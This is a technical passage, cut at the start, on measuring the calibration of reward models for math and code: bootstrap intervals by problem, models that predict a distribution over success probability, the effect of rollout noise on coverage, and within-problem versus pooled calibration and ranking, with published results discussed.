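An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty without knowing ρ by resampling whole problems:

1. Group the data by problem, and keep each problem's solutions, prefixes, scores and rollout results together.
2. From the P problems in the test, draw P at random with replacement. A problem drawn twice contributes all its prefixes twice.
3. Recompute the result, with the same bin edges and weighting as in the original test.
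4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Resampling prefixes or solutions individually would separate those that belong to the same problem and make the interval too narrow. Dividing the standard error from resampling problems by the standard error from resampling prefixes, then squaring the result, gives an estimate of the design effect.

The bootstrap procedure works well for the average of s − K/N, which can be positive or negative. It works less well for the ECE, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. In a calibrated bin, the absolute bootstrap gaps average 1.13σ, as in the correction by Kumar and colleagues, although the true gap is 0. The interval for the ECE therefore tends to be too high, and it will almost never include 0, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Bootstrap intervals are better suited to the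 signed gap in each bin of the reliability diagram.

The bootstrap can also correct the squared error in a way that allows for clustering. The evaluator estimates the variance of each bin's signed gap from the bootstrap samples, rather than from the formula for independent items, and subtracts it from the squared gap. This is reliable only if each bin contains prefixes from many problems. If a bin's 400 prefixes come from only three problems, resampling those problems gives a poor estimate of how much the gap would vary with new ones. Reports should therefore give the number of problems in each bin as well as the number of prefixes.

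To compare two PRMs, the evaluator should use the same draws of problems for both and record the difference between their errors on each draw. A draw with many hard problems tends to raise both errors, and taking the difference removes much of this shared variation. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, Park and colleagues reduced the PRM's ECE from 0.098 to 0.086 by fine-tuning it. If ρ is 0.3, the average gap of the raw PRM alone has a standard error of about 0.008, so separate intervals for the two PRMs would probably overlap. A paired bootstrap might still detect the difference of 0.012, and Park and colleagues' published rollouts would supply the outcomes.

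## Testing models that predict a distribution over success probability

A score of 0.5 can't show whether every prefix with that score has p = 0.5 or half have 0.9 and half 0.1. The budget formula allows seven samples, but in the mixed case a 99% chance of at least one success takes 38, the smallest N for which 1 − ½(0.1ᴺ + 0.9ᴺ) ≥ 0.99. Some recent PRMs therefore output several quantiles of p, or a distribution over it. The distribution describes how p varies among prefixes that the model can't distinguish, not the randomness of individual rollouts.

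### How the models represent uncertainty about p

Park and colleagues fine-tuned a PRM to output three quantiles of p. The τ quantile is the value that p falls at or below with probability τ, and they used τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For a predicted quantile q and a target t = K/8, the quantile loss is

L = τ max(0, t − q) + (1 − τ) max(0, q − t),

averaged over the three levels. Raising q slightly costs 1 − τ for each target below it and saves τ for each target above it. These balance when a share τ of the targets lies below q. The three outputs are separate, so nothing stops the 10% quantile from coming out above the 50% quantile.

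Ma and colleagues avoid such crossings by learning the whole quantile function with conditional optimal transport, a method for finding the map that turns one distribution into another with the least movement. The map is the slope g′(u, h) of a network g, where h is the PRM's hidden state for the prefix. Because g is convex in u, its slope never falls as u rises. A second convex network, f, takes success rates v as input. In the standard form of the method, training alternates between two goals:

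- g maximises E[u g′(u, h) − f(g′(u, h), h)].
- f minimises E[f(v, h)] − E[f(g′(u, h), h)].

If u is uniform between 0 and 1, the resulting map is the quantile function of the success rates. The paper describes u as the raw PRM score, so this interpretation requires rescaling the scores to be uniform.

BetaPRM, by Li and colleagues, outputs the mean μ and concentration κ of a Beta distribution with parameters α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. The variance of p is then μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1). With B as the beta function, the loss is

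−log[C(N, K) B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)] + 0.05 |μ − K/N| κ.

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of K successes in N rollouts under a beta-binomial distribution, where p is drawn from the Beta distribution and each rollout succeeds with probability p. The second term lowers κ when μ and K/N differ, and its gradient does not change μ.

That second term probably makes the distributions too wide. If p is exactly 0.5 and N is 16, K/N differs from 0.5 by 0.098 on average. Even with a perfect μ, each extra unit of κ therefore adds 0.0049 to the expected penalty, and the expected loss is smallest at κ ≈ 20. The predicted distribution over p then has a standard deviation of 0.11, although it should be 0.

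BayesianPRM, by Qiao and colleagues, has M output heads with predictions r₁ to r_M, and a further network gives them weights w₁ to w_M that add up to 1. Cross-entropy against K/N trains the heads. The weights then maximise

Σ wₘ[K log rₘ + (N − K) log(1 − rₘ)] − c₁ Σ wₘ log(M wₘ),

where the last term keeps them from concentrating on one head. To counter overestimates, the model finally multiplies each weight by exp(−rₘ/c₂), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and outputs the weighted mean. Two equally weighted heads at 0.4 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.60, for example, but with c₂ = 0.5 the output is 0.52. If the original weights gave the right distribution, the adjusted ones don't.

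### Coverage and rollout noise

The coverage of a predicted quantile is the share of prefixes whose success probability p is at or below it. A 10% quantile should have 10% coverage, and the interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles should contain p for 80% of prefixes. Coverage alone is a weak test, because a model passes if it gives every prefix the quantiles of p over the whole test set. Quantile loss also rewards a model for telling prefixes apart.

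Both measures are inaccurate when an evaluator uses K/N in place of p, because rollout noise adds E[p(1 − p)]/N to the variance of K/N.

Suppose the success probabilities of a group of prefixes vary evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, and a model predicts exactly this distribution for each prefix. The model's 10% and 90% quantiles, 0.42 and 0.58, are then correct. With eight rollouts, the observed success rate K/N is at or below 0.42 when K is 3 or less, which happens 37% of the time.

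| Coverage of | p itself | K/N, 8 rollouts | K/N, 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile (0.42) | 10% | 37% | 12% |
| 90% quantile (0.58) | 90% | 63% | 88% |
| Interval from 0.42 to 0.58 | 80% | 26% | 75% |

A correct model fails the test badly with eight rollouts per prefix. More prefixes would not help, because the error comes from the small number of rollouts for each one.

Quantile loss is also lower for the wrong answer here. At τ = 0.1, the correct quantile of 0.42 has an expected loss of 0.050 against the eight-rollout rates, while 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.031. Quantile regression on these targets would learn 0.25, which is the 10% quantile of K/8, not of p. A system that used 0.25 to set a budget for a 99% chance of success would draw 17 samples instead of nine. That estimate is too cautious, but an upper quantile learned the same way would be too optimistic.

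Rollout noise can also affect which checkpoint researchers keep. Ma and colleagues chose the one whose coverage of empirical success rates was closest to ideal across quantile levels, a rule that favours predicted distributions as wide as that of K/N. They acknowledge that noise in the targets can harm calibration, especially where success rates are near zero.

Park and colleagues support their lower quantile with a proof based on conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a bound. If p is at or above the bound with probability at least 1 − a, then sampling to a target of C gives at least one success with probability at least C(1 − a). With C = 0.99 and a = 0.1, this is about 89%. The proof assumes no cap on the number of samples and requires the held-out and new prefixes to be exchangeable, which MATH and AIME prefixes are not. It also assumes that success probabilities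 are observed. Park and colleagues note in a footnote that these values may be noisy and that more rollouts would reduce the noise, but with eight rollouts the bound applies to K/8, not p.

### Scoring the counts

An evaluator can account for the noise by turning the predicted distribution of p into a prediction for K:

Pr(K = k) = E[C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ],

where the average is over the predicted distribution. In the example, this gives K ≤ 3 a probability of 37%, which is the share that a test would find. The correct model now passes.

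The log of this probability at the observed K scores the whole distribution, and the true distribution has the best expected score. Quantile loss can instead favor a wrong distribution. In the example, a Beta distribution with the mean and variance of K/8 is too wide for p. Its 10% quantile is about 0.25, so it has a lower quantile loss at that level than the correct distribution. The correct distribution has the higher log-likelihood, by an average of 0.10 per prefix.

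For BetaPRM, the formula gives the beta-binomial likelihood, which is also the main part of its training loss. The same test works for a full quantile function if the evaluator averages the binomial probability over many evenly spaced quantile levels. Three quantiles don't determine a distribution, so testing a model like Park and colleagues' requires assuming something about the values in between.

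A likelihood can rank two models but doesn't show what is wrong with either. For BetaPRM, an evaluator can check κ separately by grouping prefixes with similar predictions and comparing the average of (K/N − μ)² with the variance that the model implies,

μ(1 − μ)/N × [1 + (N − 1)/(κ + 1)].

For μ = 0.5, κ = 20 and N = 16, the implied value is 0.027. If every prefix in the group really had p = 0.5, the observed value would be about 0.016, which would show that κ is too low.

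### Reducing the distribution to one number

The Brier score and ECE need a single score per prefix, and the mean of the predicted distribution is the right choice for both. The mean minimises expected squared error, and calibration requires the score to match the average success rate. Rollout noise doesn't change this choice, because K/N and p have the same mean, though they may have different medians.

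When the distribution of the success probability p is skewed, scoring a correct model by its median instead of its mean can make it look miscalibrated. Suppose the prefixes come from hard problems, most of them nearly hopeless and a few promising, and the τ quantile of p is τ⁴. The median is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and the mean is the average of τ⁴ over τ from 0 to 1, which is 0.2. A model that predicts this distribution for every prefix is right at every quantile. But if the evaluator uses the median as the score, every score is 0.0625 while 20% of rollouts succeed. The ECE is then 0.1375, and the Brier score is 0.1375² ≈ 0.019 higher than it would be with the mean. For easy problems with the mirror image of this distribution, the median is 0.9375 and the mean is 0.8, so a correct model scored by its median would look overconfident.

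Park and colleagues report the Brier score and ECE of the predicted median, so their results may understate how well calibrated the fine-tuned PRM is. After fine-tuning, underestimates made up 62% of its Brier score on AIME prefixes from R1-Llama-8B, up from 3% before. Predicting the median would produce this pattern when a few prefixes are much more promising than the rest. The median can't be the whole explanation, because overestimates still made up 86% of the Brier score for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a fourth output for the mean, trained with squared error, would settle the question with almost no overhead.

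### Published calibration results

Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced both the Brier score and the ECE for all six language models on both test sets. The highest ECE after fine-tuning was 0.152 on MATH500 and 0.098 on the AIME. These results cover only the median. The paper doesn't report coverage for the 10% quantile, which the sampling budgets depend on. Good results in the budget experiments don't establish that this lower bound is accurate, because even the 90% quantile often gave fairly high accuracy with far fewer samples.

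Ma and colleagues compared optimal transport with a quantile regression baseline on three PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, whose developers used only automatically generated labels. The table gives the change from the raw scores, averaged over the six language models. Negative values are improvements.

| PRM and problems | Brier score, transport | Brier score, quantile regression | ECE, transport | ECE, quantile regression |
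|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH500 | −43.6% | −24.7% | −69.5% | −47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, AIME | −65.9% | −46.9% | −51.6% | −25.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B, MATH500 | −18.0% | −21.4% | −25.7% | −22.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B, AIME | −43.8% | −36.3% | −32.5% | −19.5% |
| Math-Shepherd, MATH500 | −5.8% | +15.8% | −9.0% | +1.2% |
| Math-Shepherd, AIME | +52.2% | +62.4% | +48.4% | +56.3% |

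The comparison uses the mean for optimal transport and the median for quantile regression, which favours transport on both measures. This difference can't explain all of transport's advantage, because transport also did better on quantile loss, which applies equally to both methods. With the Qwen PRM, its quantile loss was lower in 11 of 12 combinations of language model and test set. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, the loss was 0.068 for transport and 0.123 for quantile regression.

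The baseline is also simpler than the method it represents, because it is a single linear layer on stored hidden states, while Park and colleagues also adjusted weights inside the PRM. The transport networks had settings tuned for each model. The results therefore support this transport model over a linear baseline, but they don't show that transport is better than full fine-tuning. The MATH500 figures include training problems, so the AIME rows are the better test of new problems. On AIME, both methods made Math-Shepherd much worse. For R1-Qwen-7B, transport raised Math-Shepherd's Brier score from 0.172 to 0.466. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to unreliable signals in the underlying PRM.

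Li and colleagues tested whether BetaPRM was useful, but did not test its calibration. When it chose among 16 solutions to problems with images, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the base model. They also used BetaPRM's standard deviations to decide when to stop sampling and which prefixes to continue. On the MathVision problems, this gave 26.0% accuracy with 965,000 tokens, compared with 22.4% and 1,225,000 tokens for a standard PRM that used √(μ(1 − μ)) as its measure of uncertainty. This suggests that κ carries useful information, but the two methods also took μ from different PRMs. The results don't establish calibration because a model can rank prefixes correctly by uncertainty and still give each one a distribution twice as wide as it should be.

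Qiao and colleagues provide a calibration test of both BetaPRM and BayesianPRM. InternVL3-8B wrote 16 rollouts from each of their 4,000 prefixes, and a language model judged the answers. They trained every PRM from the same base model with three random seeds. Averaged over the benchmarks, the results were:

| Measure | Standard PRM | BetaPRM | BayesianPRM | Change, BayesianPRM against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
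| Brier score | 0.209 | 0.225 | 0.173 | −17.2% |
| Positive Brier score | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.148 | −24.1% |
| ECE | 0.257 | 0.286 | 0.186 | −27.7% |
| ACE | 0.207 | 0.212 | 0.168 | −19.2% |

BayesianPRM was better on all four measures on every benchmark. BetaPRM's slightly worse results measure only its mean, so they are not evidence against κ. The BayesianPRM results also test only the weighted mean of the heads, not their spread.

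The test also can't separate the effect of unfamiliar problems from the effect of a new completing model, the two sources of error that BayesianPRM is meant to address. The problems were new, and the completing model came from outside the InternVL2.5 family, which generated the training rollouts. A second set of rollouts from the same 4,000 prefixes, using one of the InternVL2.5 models, would separate the two effects. Scoring the observed counts under each reward model's full predicted distribution would need no new rollouts.

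## Calibration within a single problem

A reward model can be calibrated over a whole test set but miscalibrated on every problem in it. Suppose an ORM gives a score of 0.5 to every solution to two problems, an easy one where 90% of solutions are correct and a hard one where 10% are. If both problems have the same number of solutions, half of all the solutions are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated when pooled, but they are off by 0.4 on each problem.

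Pooled calibration, also called marginal calibration, requires E[Y | S = s] = s. Within-problem calibration adds the problem X to the condition:

E[Y | S = s, X = x] = s

for every problem x and every score s that its solutions receive. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, write the left side as a curve hₓ(s), the chance that a solution to problem x with score s passes the checker. They warn that a single calibration rule may not transfer, because this curve can differ between problems. If hₓ(s) = s on every problem, the pooled scores are calibrated too. The two problems above show that the reverse doesn't hold.

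### Average, slope and ranking

Suppose a language model solves a problem by one of two methods, each half the time. Method A succeeds in 70% of attempts and method B in 30%, so the overall success rate is 0.5. Five reward models score the solutions like this:

| Score for A | Score for B | Average score | Slope | AUC within the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | 0.50 |
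| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.30 |

The slope is the difference between the methods' success rates divided by the difference between their scores. The within-problem AUC (many papers write AUROC) is the probability that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong solution to the same problem, with ties counting half. A correct solution comes from method A with probability 0.7, and a wrong solution comes from method A with probability 0.3, so the AUC in the top row is 0.7 × 0.7 + ½(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70.

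Only the models that score 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5, are calibrated on this problem. The constant score of 0.5 has the right average but is useless for choosing a solution. The models that score 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.5, are miscalibrated but rank solutions just as well as the model in the top row. Average, slope and ranking therefore need to be measured separately.

### Ranking within problems and across them

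A high AUC over a whole test set doesn't show that a score can rank solutions to the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one response is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

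Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUC into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC,

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both solutions belong to the same problem. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, and they contribute 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. Of the other 82 pairs, 81 are in the right order, which adds 0.81.

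Real test sets have a much smaller λ. If each of J problems has the same number of solutions, then

λ = (average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) / (J × o(1 − o)),

where pⱼ is the success rate on problem j and o is the overall rate. The average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is never larger than o(1 − o), so λ is at most 1/J. For the 500 problems on which Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM, at least 99.8% of the pairs compare attempts at different problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the data would also support a within-problem AUC.

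Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of ranking for token certainty, which reflects how strongly a language model prefers its most likely next tokens. People use token certainty for the same purposes as a reward model, although it is not one. The study covered five language models, two years of AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond. Its best-performing measure, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the 20th most likely, averaged over the response.

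| Comparison, using the logit gap | Average result |
|---|---|
| AUC within questions, each question counting equally | 0.615 |
| Pairs from the same question, each pair counting equally | 0.583 |
| Pairs from different questions | 0.801 |
| All pairs (pooled AUC) | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled result is almost identical to the one for those pairs. When two questions were compared, the one with the higher average certainty had the higher success rate 74.0% of the time. Part of this figure's lead over the within-question AUC of 0.615 comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly, which can't enter a within-question test. Without those questions, the figure fell to 66.6%, and the lead was no longer statistically clear.

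Bulut found a sharper contrast in a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from a language model's hidden states. After only four tokens of a response, the probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, its within-problem AUC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The two tests used different samples, with eight responses to each of 128 problems in the pooled test and 256 responses to each of the 22 in the within-problem test, but those 22 problems contained 94% of all the failures.

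Knowing a problem's difficulty is enough for a high pooled AUC. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 using only the success rate of the other solutions to the same problem, and the pooled AUC was 0.873. Within a problem, the same rule has an AUC of exactly 0 because it scores every correct solution below every wrong one. If five of ten solutions are correct, each correct one scores 4/9, since four of the other nine are correct, and each wrong one scores 5/9. An evaluator should therefore compare a within-problem AUC with 0.5 rather than with this rule's result.

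Many test sets have only one solution per problem, which makes λ zero. The evaluator can then restrict comparisons to solutions from problems of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for a method that estimates confidence from a model's record on earlier tasks, and measures difficulty by how many of three other models solved the problem. Under this restriction, the method's AUC lead over the confidence that models state in words shrank from 0.08 to 0.05, so some of its advantage came from recognising hard problems.

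For reward models, Dughmi and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each problem, using 512 sampled solutions and only problems with at least one correct solution:

| Reward model and problems | Mean AUC | Middle half of problems | Share of problems above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B, 83 programming problems | 0.865 | 0.779 to 0.980 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 27 competition math problems | 0.597 | 0.443 to 0.785 | 70% |

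Park and colleagues found the same math PRM to be overconfident on AIME problems. Here it did no better than guessing on about three problems in ten. Part of the spread in AUC is due to chance. If only one of the 512 solutions is correct, the AUC depends entirely on that solution's rank, so random scores would give any value from 0 to 1 with about equal probability.

### Selecting the best of eight solutions

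Pooled calibration can disappear when a system picks one solution per problem. Suppose easy and hard problems are equally common, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A reward model gives a high score to 90% of the solutions to easy problems and 10% of the solutions to hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Among all solutions with the high score, the share that are correct is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82.

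The same calculation gives 0.18 for the low score. If the two scores are 0.82 and 0.18, the model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, and its pooled AUC is also 0.82.

Now a language model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the system picks one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. An easy problem almost always has at least one high-scoring solution, since the chance of none is 0.1⁸. A hard problem has one with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. Correctness doesn't depend on the score within a problem, so picks from easy problems are still correct 90% of the time and picks from hard problems 10%. Among the picks with a high score, the accuracy is

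(1 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.57) = 0.61.

The score of 0.82 is now too high by 0.21, and the error grows with the number of solutions:

| Solutions per problem | Accuracy of picks that score 0.82 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.51 |

Hard problems account for a tenth of the high-scoring solutions but more than a third of those picked. Beam search distorts calibration the same way when it keeps an equal number of candidates from each problem.

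The selection doesn't help accuracy either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) defines best-of-N accuracy separately for each problem, using the score distributions of its correct and wrong solutions. In this example the two distributions are identical on every problem, so the system solves 50% of the problems, as it would by picking at random.

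A model with within-problem calibration doesn't have this weakness. If the solutions are independent samples and the system picks one using only their scores, a pick with score s on problem x is correct with probability hₓ(s), which equals s.

An evaluator can test for the problem by computing the ECE and Brier score of the picks alone, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does. In the example, the ECE rises from 0 for all solutions to 0.18 for the best of eight. This test needs no extra labels if the solutions are already labeled, but its result applies only to the number of samples used.

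### Why a separate ECE for each problem fails

The obvious way to test within-problem calibration is to compute the ECE on each problem and average the results. With few solutions per problem, the answer is mostly noise. Suppose a problem has five solutions, each with a score and a success probability of 0.5, so the model is perfect and all five share a bin. The number of correct solutions, K, follows a binomial distribution, and the expected gap is

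(2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1) / 32 = 0.19.

The numerator counts the 32 equally likely sequences of results. Two of them have K = 0 or 5 and a gap of 0.5, ten have K = 1 or 4 and a gap of 0.3, and 20 have K = 2 or 3 and a gap of 0.1.

Testing more problems doesn't reduce this bias, because every problem has the same expected gap. A model that gives 0.5 to problems with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 is wrong by 0.2 on every problem, but its average measured gap would be 0.25, only 0.06 more than the perfect model's 0.19. Lowering the perfect model's expected gap to 0.02 would take about 400 solutions per problem.

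### Testing all problems together

An evaluator can estimate how much the errors vary between problems without a precise estimate for any single problem. Let rᵢⱼ = yᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ be the result minus the score for solution i to problem j. Let r̄ⱼ be the average of these residuals over the problem's mⱼ solutions, and vⱼ their sample variance. If the solutions are independent, the noise in r̄ⱼ has an expected variance of vⱼ/mⱼ, so

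D² = (1/J) Σ (r̄ⱼ² − vⱼ/mⱼ)

estimates the mean squared error of the per-problem averages. Subtracting the square of the overall average residual leaves approximately the variance between problems.

With five solutions per problem, r̄ⱼ² averages 0.16 + 0.018 = 0.178 for the score of 0.5 on problems with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the noise correction, which averages 0.018, leaves 0.16, the square of the true error of 0.4. For the perfect model with p = 0.5, r̄ⱼ² and the correction both average 0.05, so the estimate averages 0.

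The quantity r̄ⱼ² − vⱼ/mⱼ equals the average product of the residuals of two different solutions to problem j. If the scores are right on average for each problem, one solution's residual doesn't help predict another's, and the products average zero. The test therefore needs only two solutions per problem. With five solutions to each of 500 problems and success probabilities near 0.5, the standard error of D² is about 0.0035. A typical per-problem error of 0.1 would give D² = 0.01, nearly three times the standard error.

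For PRMs, the evaluator can use K/N − s as the residual, but should only multiply residuals from different solutions, because prefixes of the same solution share their early text. The rollouts published by Park and colleagues have eight solutions per problem, which is enough for this calculation.

D² tests only the averages. To test the slope as well, an evaluator can fit a hierarchical logistic regression to all the problems together:

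logit Pr(Y = 1) = a + uⱼ + (b + vⱼ) logit(s),

where logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)). Here uⱼ and vⱼ are problem j's deviations from the overall intercept and slope, and the model assumes that they come from normal distributions with mean 0. Perfect within-problem calibration means a = 0, b = 1 and no variation in uⱼ or vⱼ. For the two problems that both score 0.5, logit(s) is 0 and the true log-odds are +2.2 and −2.2, so the regression would attribute the whole error to uⱼ.

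*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression of this form to recalibrate scores, but with groups of questions instead of single problems and the raw score instead of its logit. The regression has the advantage of partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for a group with little data towards those for the whole set, so a few lucky results don't produce an extreme curve.

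The regression can mislead when easier problems receive higher scores, because it assumes that uⱼ is unrelated to the scores. In the best-of-eight example, the score has no connection with correctness within any problem, but with few solutions per problem the fitted slope would still be positive. The usual remedy is to separate a solution's score from the average for its problem. With z for logit(s) and z̄ⱼ for its average on problem j, the regression becomes

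logit Pr(Y = 1) = a + uⱼ + (b₁ + vⱼ)(z − z̄ⱼ) + b₂z̄ⱼ.

The within-problem slope b₁ would be close to 0 in that example. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong give almost no information about b₁. Evaluators must clip scores of exactly 0 or 1 because their logits are infinite, and the choice of clipping threshold can affect the slope.

### Calibration over groups of problems

Grouping similar problems gives an evaluator more data per estimate. Manggala and colleagues call a score QA-calibrated if E[Y | S = s, G = g] = s for every group g of questions and answers. They measure error as the average of |E[Y | S, G] − S|. A single group gives ordinary pooled calibration, and a separate group for each problem gives within-problem calibration. In their example, four answers all score 0.8 and have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The scores are calibrated when pooled,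 but the lower pair of probabilities averages 0.65 and the higher pair 0.95.

They automatically grouped questions and answers with similar text. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the Mistral model's stated numerical confidence had a grouped error of 0.639. Ordinary logistic rescaling reduced this to 0.258, and their hierarchical method reduced it to 0.149. A version that rescaled all groups with one curve before adjusting each group separately reached 0.160, so the group-specific curves added little in this case.

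Manggala and colleagues suggest about 400 labelled answers per bin, when the whole set has 5,000, to guarantee that every group and score bin is accurate to within 0.1. Few evaluators will have that many solutions to a single problem, but they may have that many across all geometry problems.

Groups can also overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every set in a chosen family of large sets:

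|E[Y | S = s, X in G] − s| ≤ α for every set G in the family,

leaving aside scores that are very rare in a set. One problem might belong to the sets "geometry", "answer is a fraction" and "statement longer than 100 words" at the same time. To test a reward model, an evaluator would calculate the signed gap for each set and score bin and get its uncertainty by resampling problems. With 20 sets and five bins there are 100 gaps, so about five would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance even for a perfect model. The intervals need to be wider to allow for this.

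The choice of sets must not depend on the results under test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds, after the outcomes are known, a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have failed to detect their potential, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore allow only sets that someone could have identified efficiently from the data available beforehand. For reward models, this permits groups based on the problem text but not a group of the problems that turned out to have the most successes.

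### Hidden miscalibration regimes

Evaluators may not know in advance which groups matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for regions of similar inputs where a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low. They define a miscalibration field,

δ(x) = E[Y − S | X = x],

which is negative where the model is overconfident. To estimate it at x, they average the residuals of nearby inputs, giving closer ones more weight. A neural network learns what counts as "nearby" by trying to make the squared local averages as large as possible. If it put overconfident and underconfident inputs together, their residuals would cancel and the averages would be small. A penalty prevents the network from isolating each input, which would make the local averages fit noise.

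One simulation had three clusters of inputs, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The estimated field correlated at 0.95 with the true field, even though the method had no cluster labels.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models on four benchmarks, three of exam questions and one of human preferences between responses. For each of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the method found one region where the model was overconfident and one where it was underconfident. In 18 pairs, the calibration error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the error on the whole test set. The worse region in those 18 pairs contained 41% of the test examples on average.

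The researchers located the regions using training data and measured the errors in them on separate test data, which guards against mistaking chance errors for miscalibration. Choosing the worse of two regions by its test error still exaggerates the gap a little. The researchers also found that correcting confidence region by region reduced the errors in both kinds of miscalibrated region. Standard rescaling improved calibration overall but often made it worse where it had been good.

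None of the 12 models was a reward model for math or code, so the result of 18 out of 48 can't be assumed to hold for PRMs. The method also finds regions rather than errors on single problems, and it doesn't explain those regions. For a reward model, it could suggest groups for an evaluator to confirm on new problems.

### Miscalibration or missing information

One can object that a per-problem error is not a calibration failure. A model that can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones can do no better than score both 0.5. Its error is grouping loss, which rescaling the scores can't remove. The objection is stronger for a test that conditions on the full solution. Such a test would accept only scores of 0 and 1, because every finished solution is either correct or wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly note that calibration on every subpopulation would essentially require perfect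 predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample.

To test whether the information was really missing, evaluators can fit a second model that predicts the residual Y − S from the problem text, then try it on new problems. If its predictions hold up, the text contained usable information that the reward model left out of its score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's regional corrections provide this kind of evidence for language models' confidence. Failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a better second model might find it. Some information, such as the identity of the completing model, is missing by design.

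The objection is a good reason not to call every per-problem error miscalibration, but the errors can still do harm. In the best-of-eight example, the picks that score 0.82 are correct 61% of the time, which misleads anyone who relies on the score, whether or not the reward model could have detected the problem's difficulty. The single problem is also a natural unit for measuring calibration, because selection and reinforcement learning compare solutions to the same problem.

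### What each use requires

**Selecting an answer.** Best-of-N needs only the right ranking within each problem. *HSRM* (2026) trains a reward model for this purpose. It uses the standard pairwise loss, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem and σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training doesn't determine the average score for a problem, and there is no reason to read the score as a probability. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this gave a within-problem AUC of 0.718 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 85.93%, both better than training on each solution separately with cross-entropy.

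Even the within-problem AUC is only a rough guide to selection, because selection depends on the top of the ranking. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, and one wrong solution ranks first while the other three rank last. The system then picks a wrong solution, even though 12 of the 16 correct–wrong pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

Weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, also depends on the size of the scores. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four responses share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while a single correct response scores 2. The correct response ranks above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2.

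**Searching with a checker.** If checking a solution has a cost, a system can check the highest-scoring solutions first and stop when one passes. Dughmi and colleagues' search uses only the order of the scores and alternates between generating more solutions and checking the highest-scoring ones. It solved every problem that had a correct solution among the samples. The lowest-cost fixed plan that did the same cost 2.9 times as much on math and 5.5 times as much on code. Their proof that the search's cost stays within a constant factor of the best possible assumes that hₓ(s) never falls as the score rises. A problem with a true AUC below 0.5 violates this assumption, so the guarantee is doubtful for some of their math problems.

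**Allocating samples across problems.** Calculating a sampling budget from scores requires their average to be right on each problem, but how they rank responses within a problem doesn't matter. A cruder scheme can work with scores that tend to be lower on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues kept sampling responses to a question until 32 had high certainty over their first 1,000 tokens, up to a limit of 256 responses. This used 82.4% fewer tokens than always taking 256 samples, and accuracy under majority voting fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. They then weighted the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens, which ranked responses to the same question better, and accuracy rose to 79.54%. The certainty threshold still had to be set separately for each model on other data.

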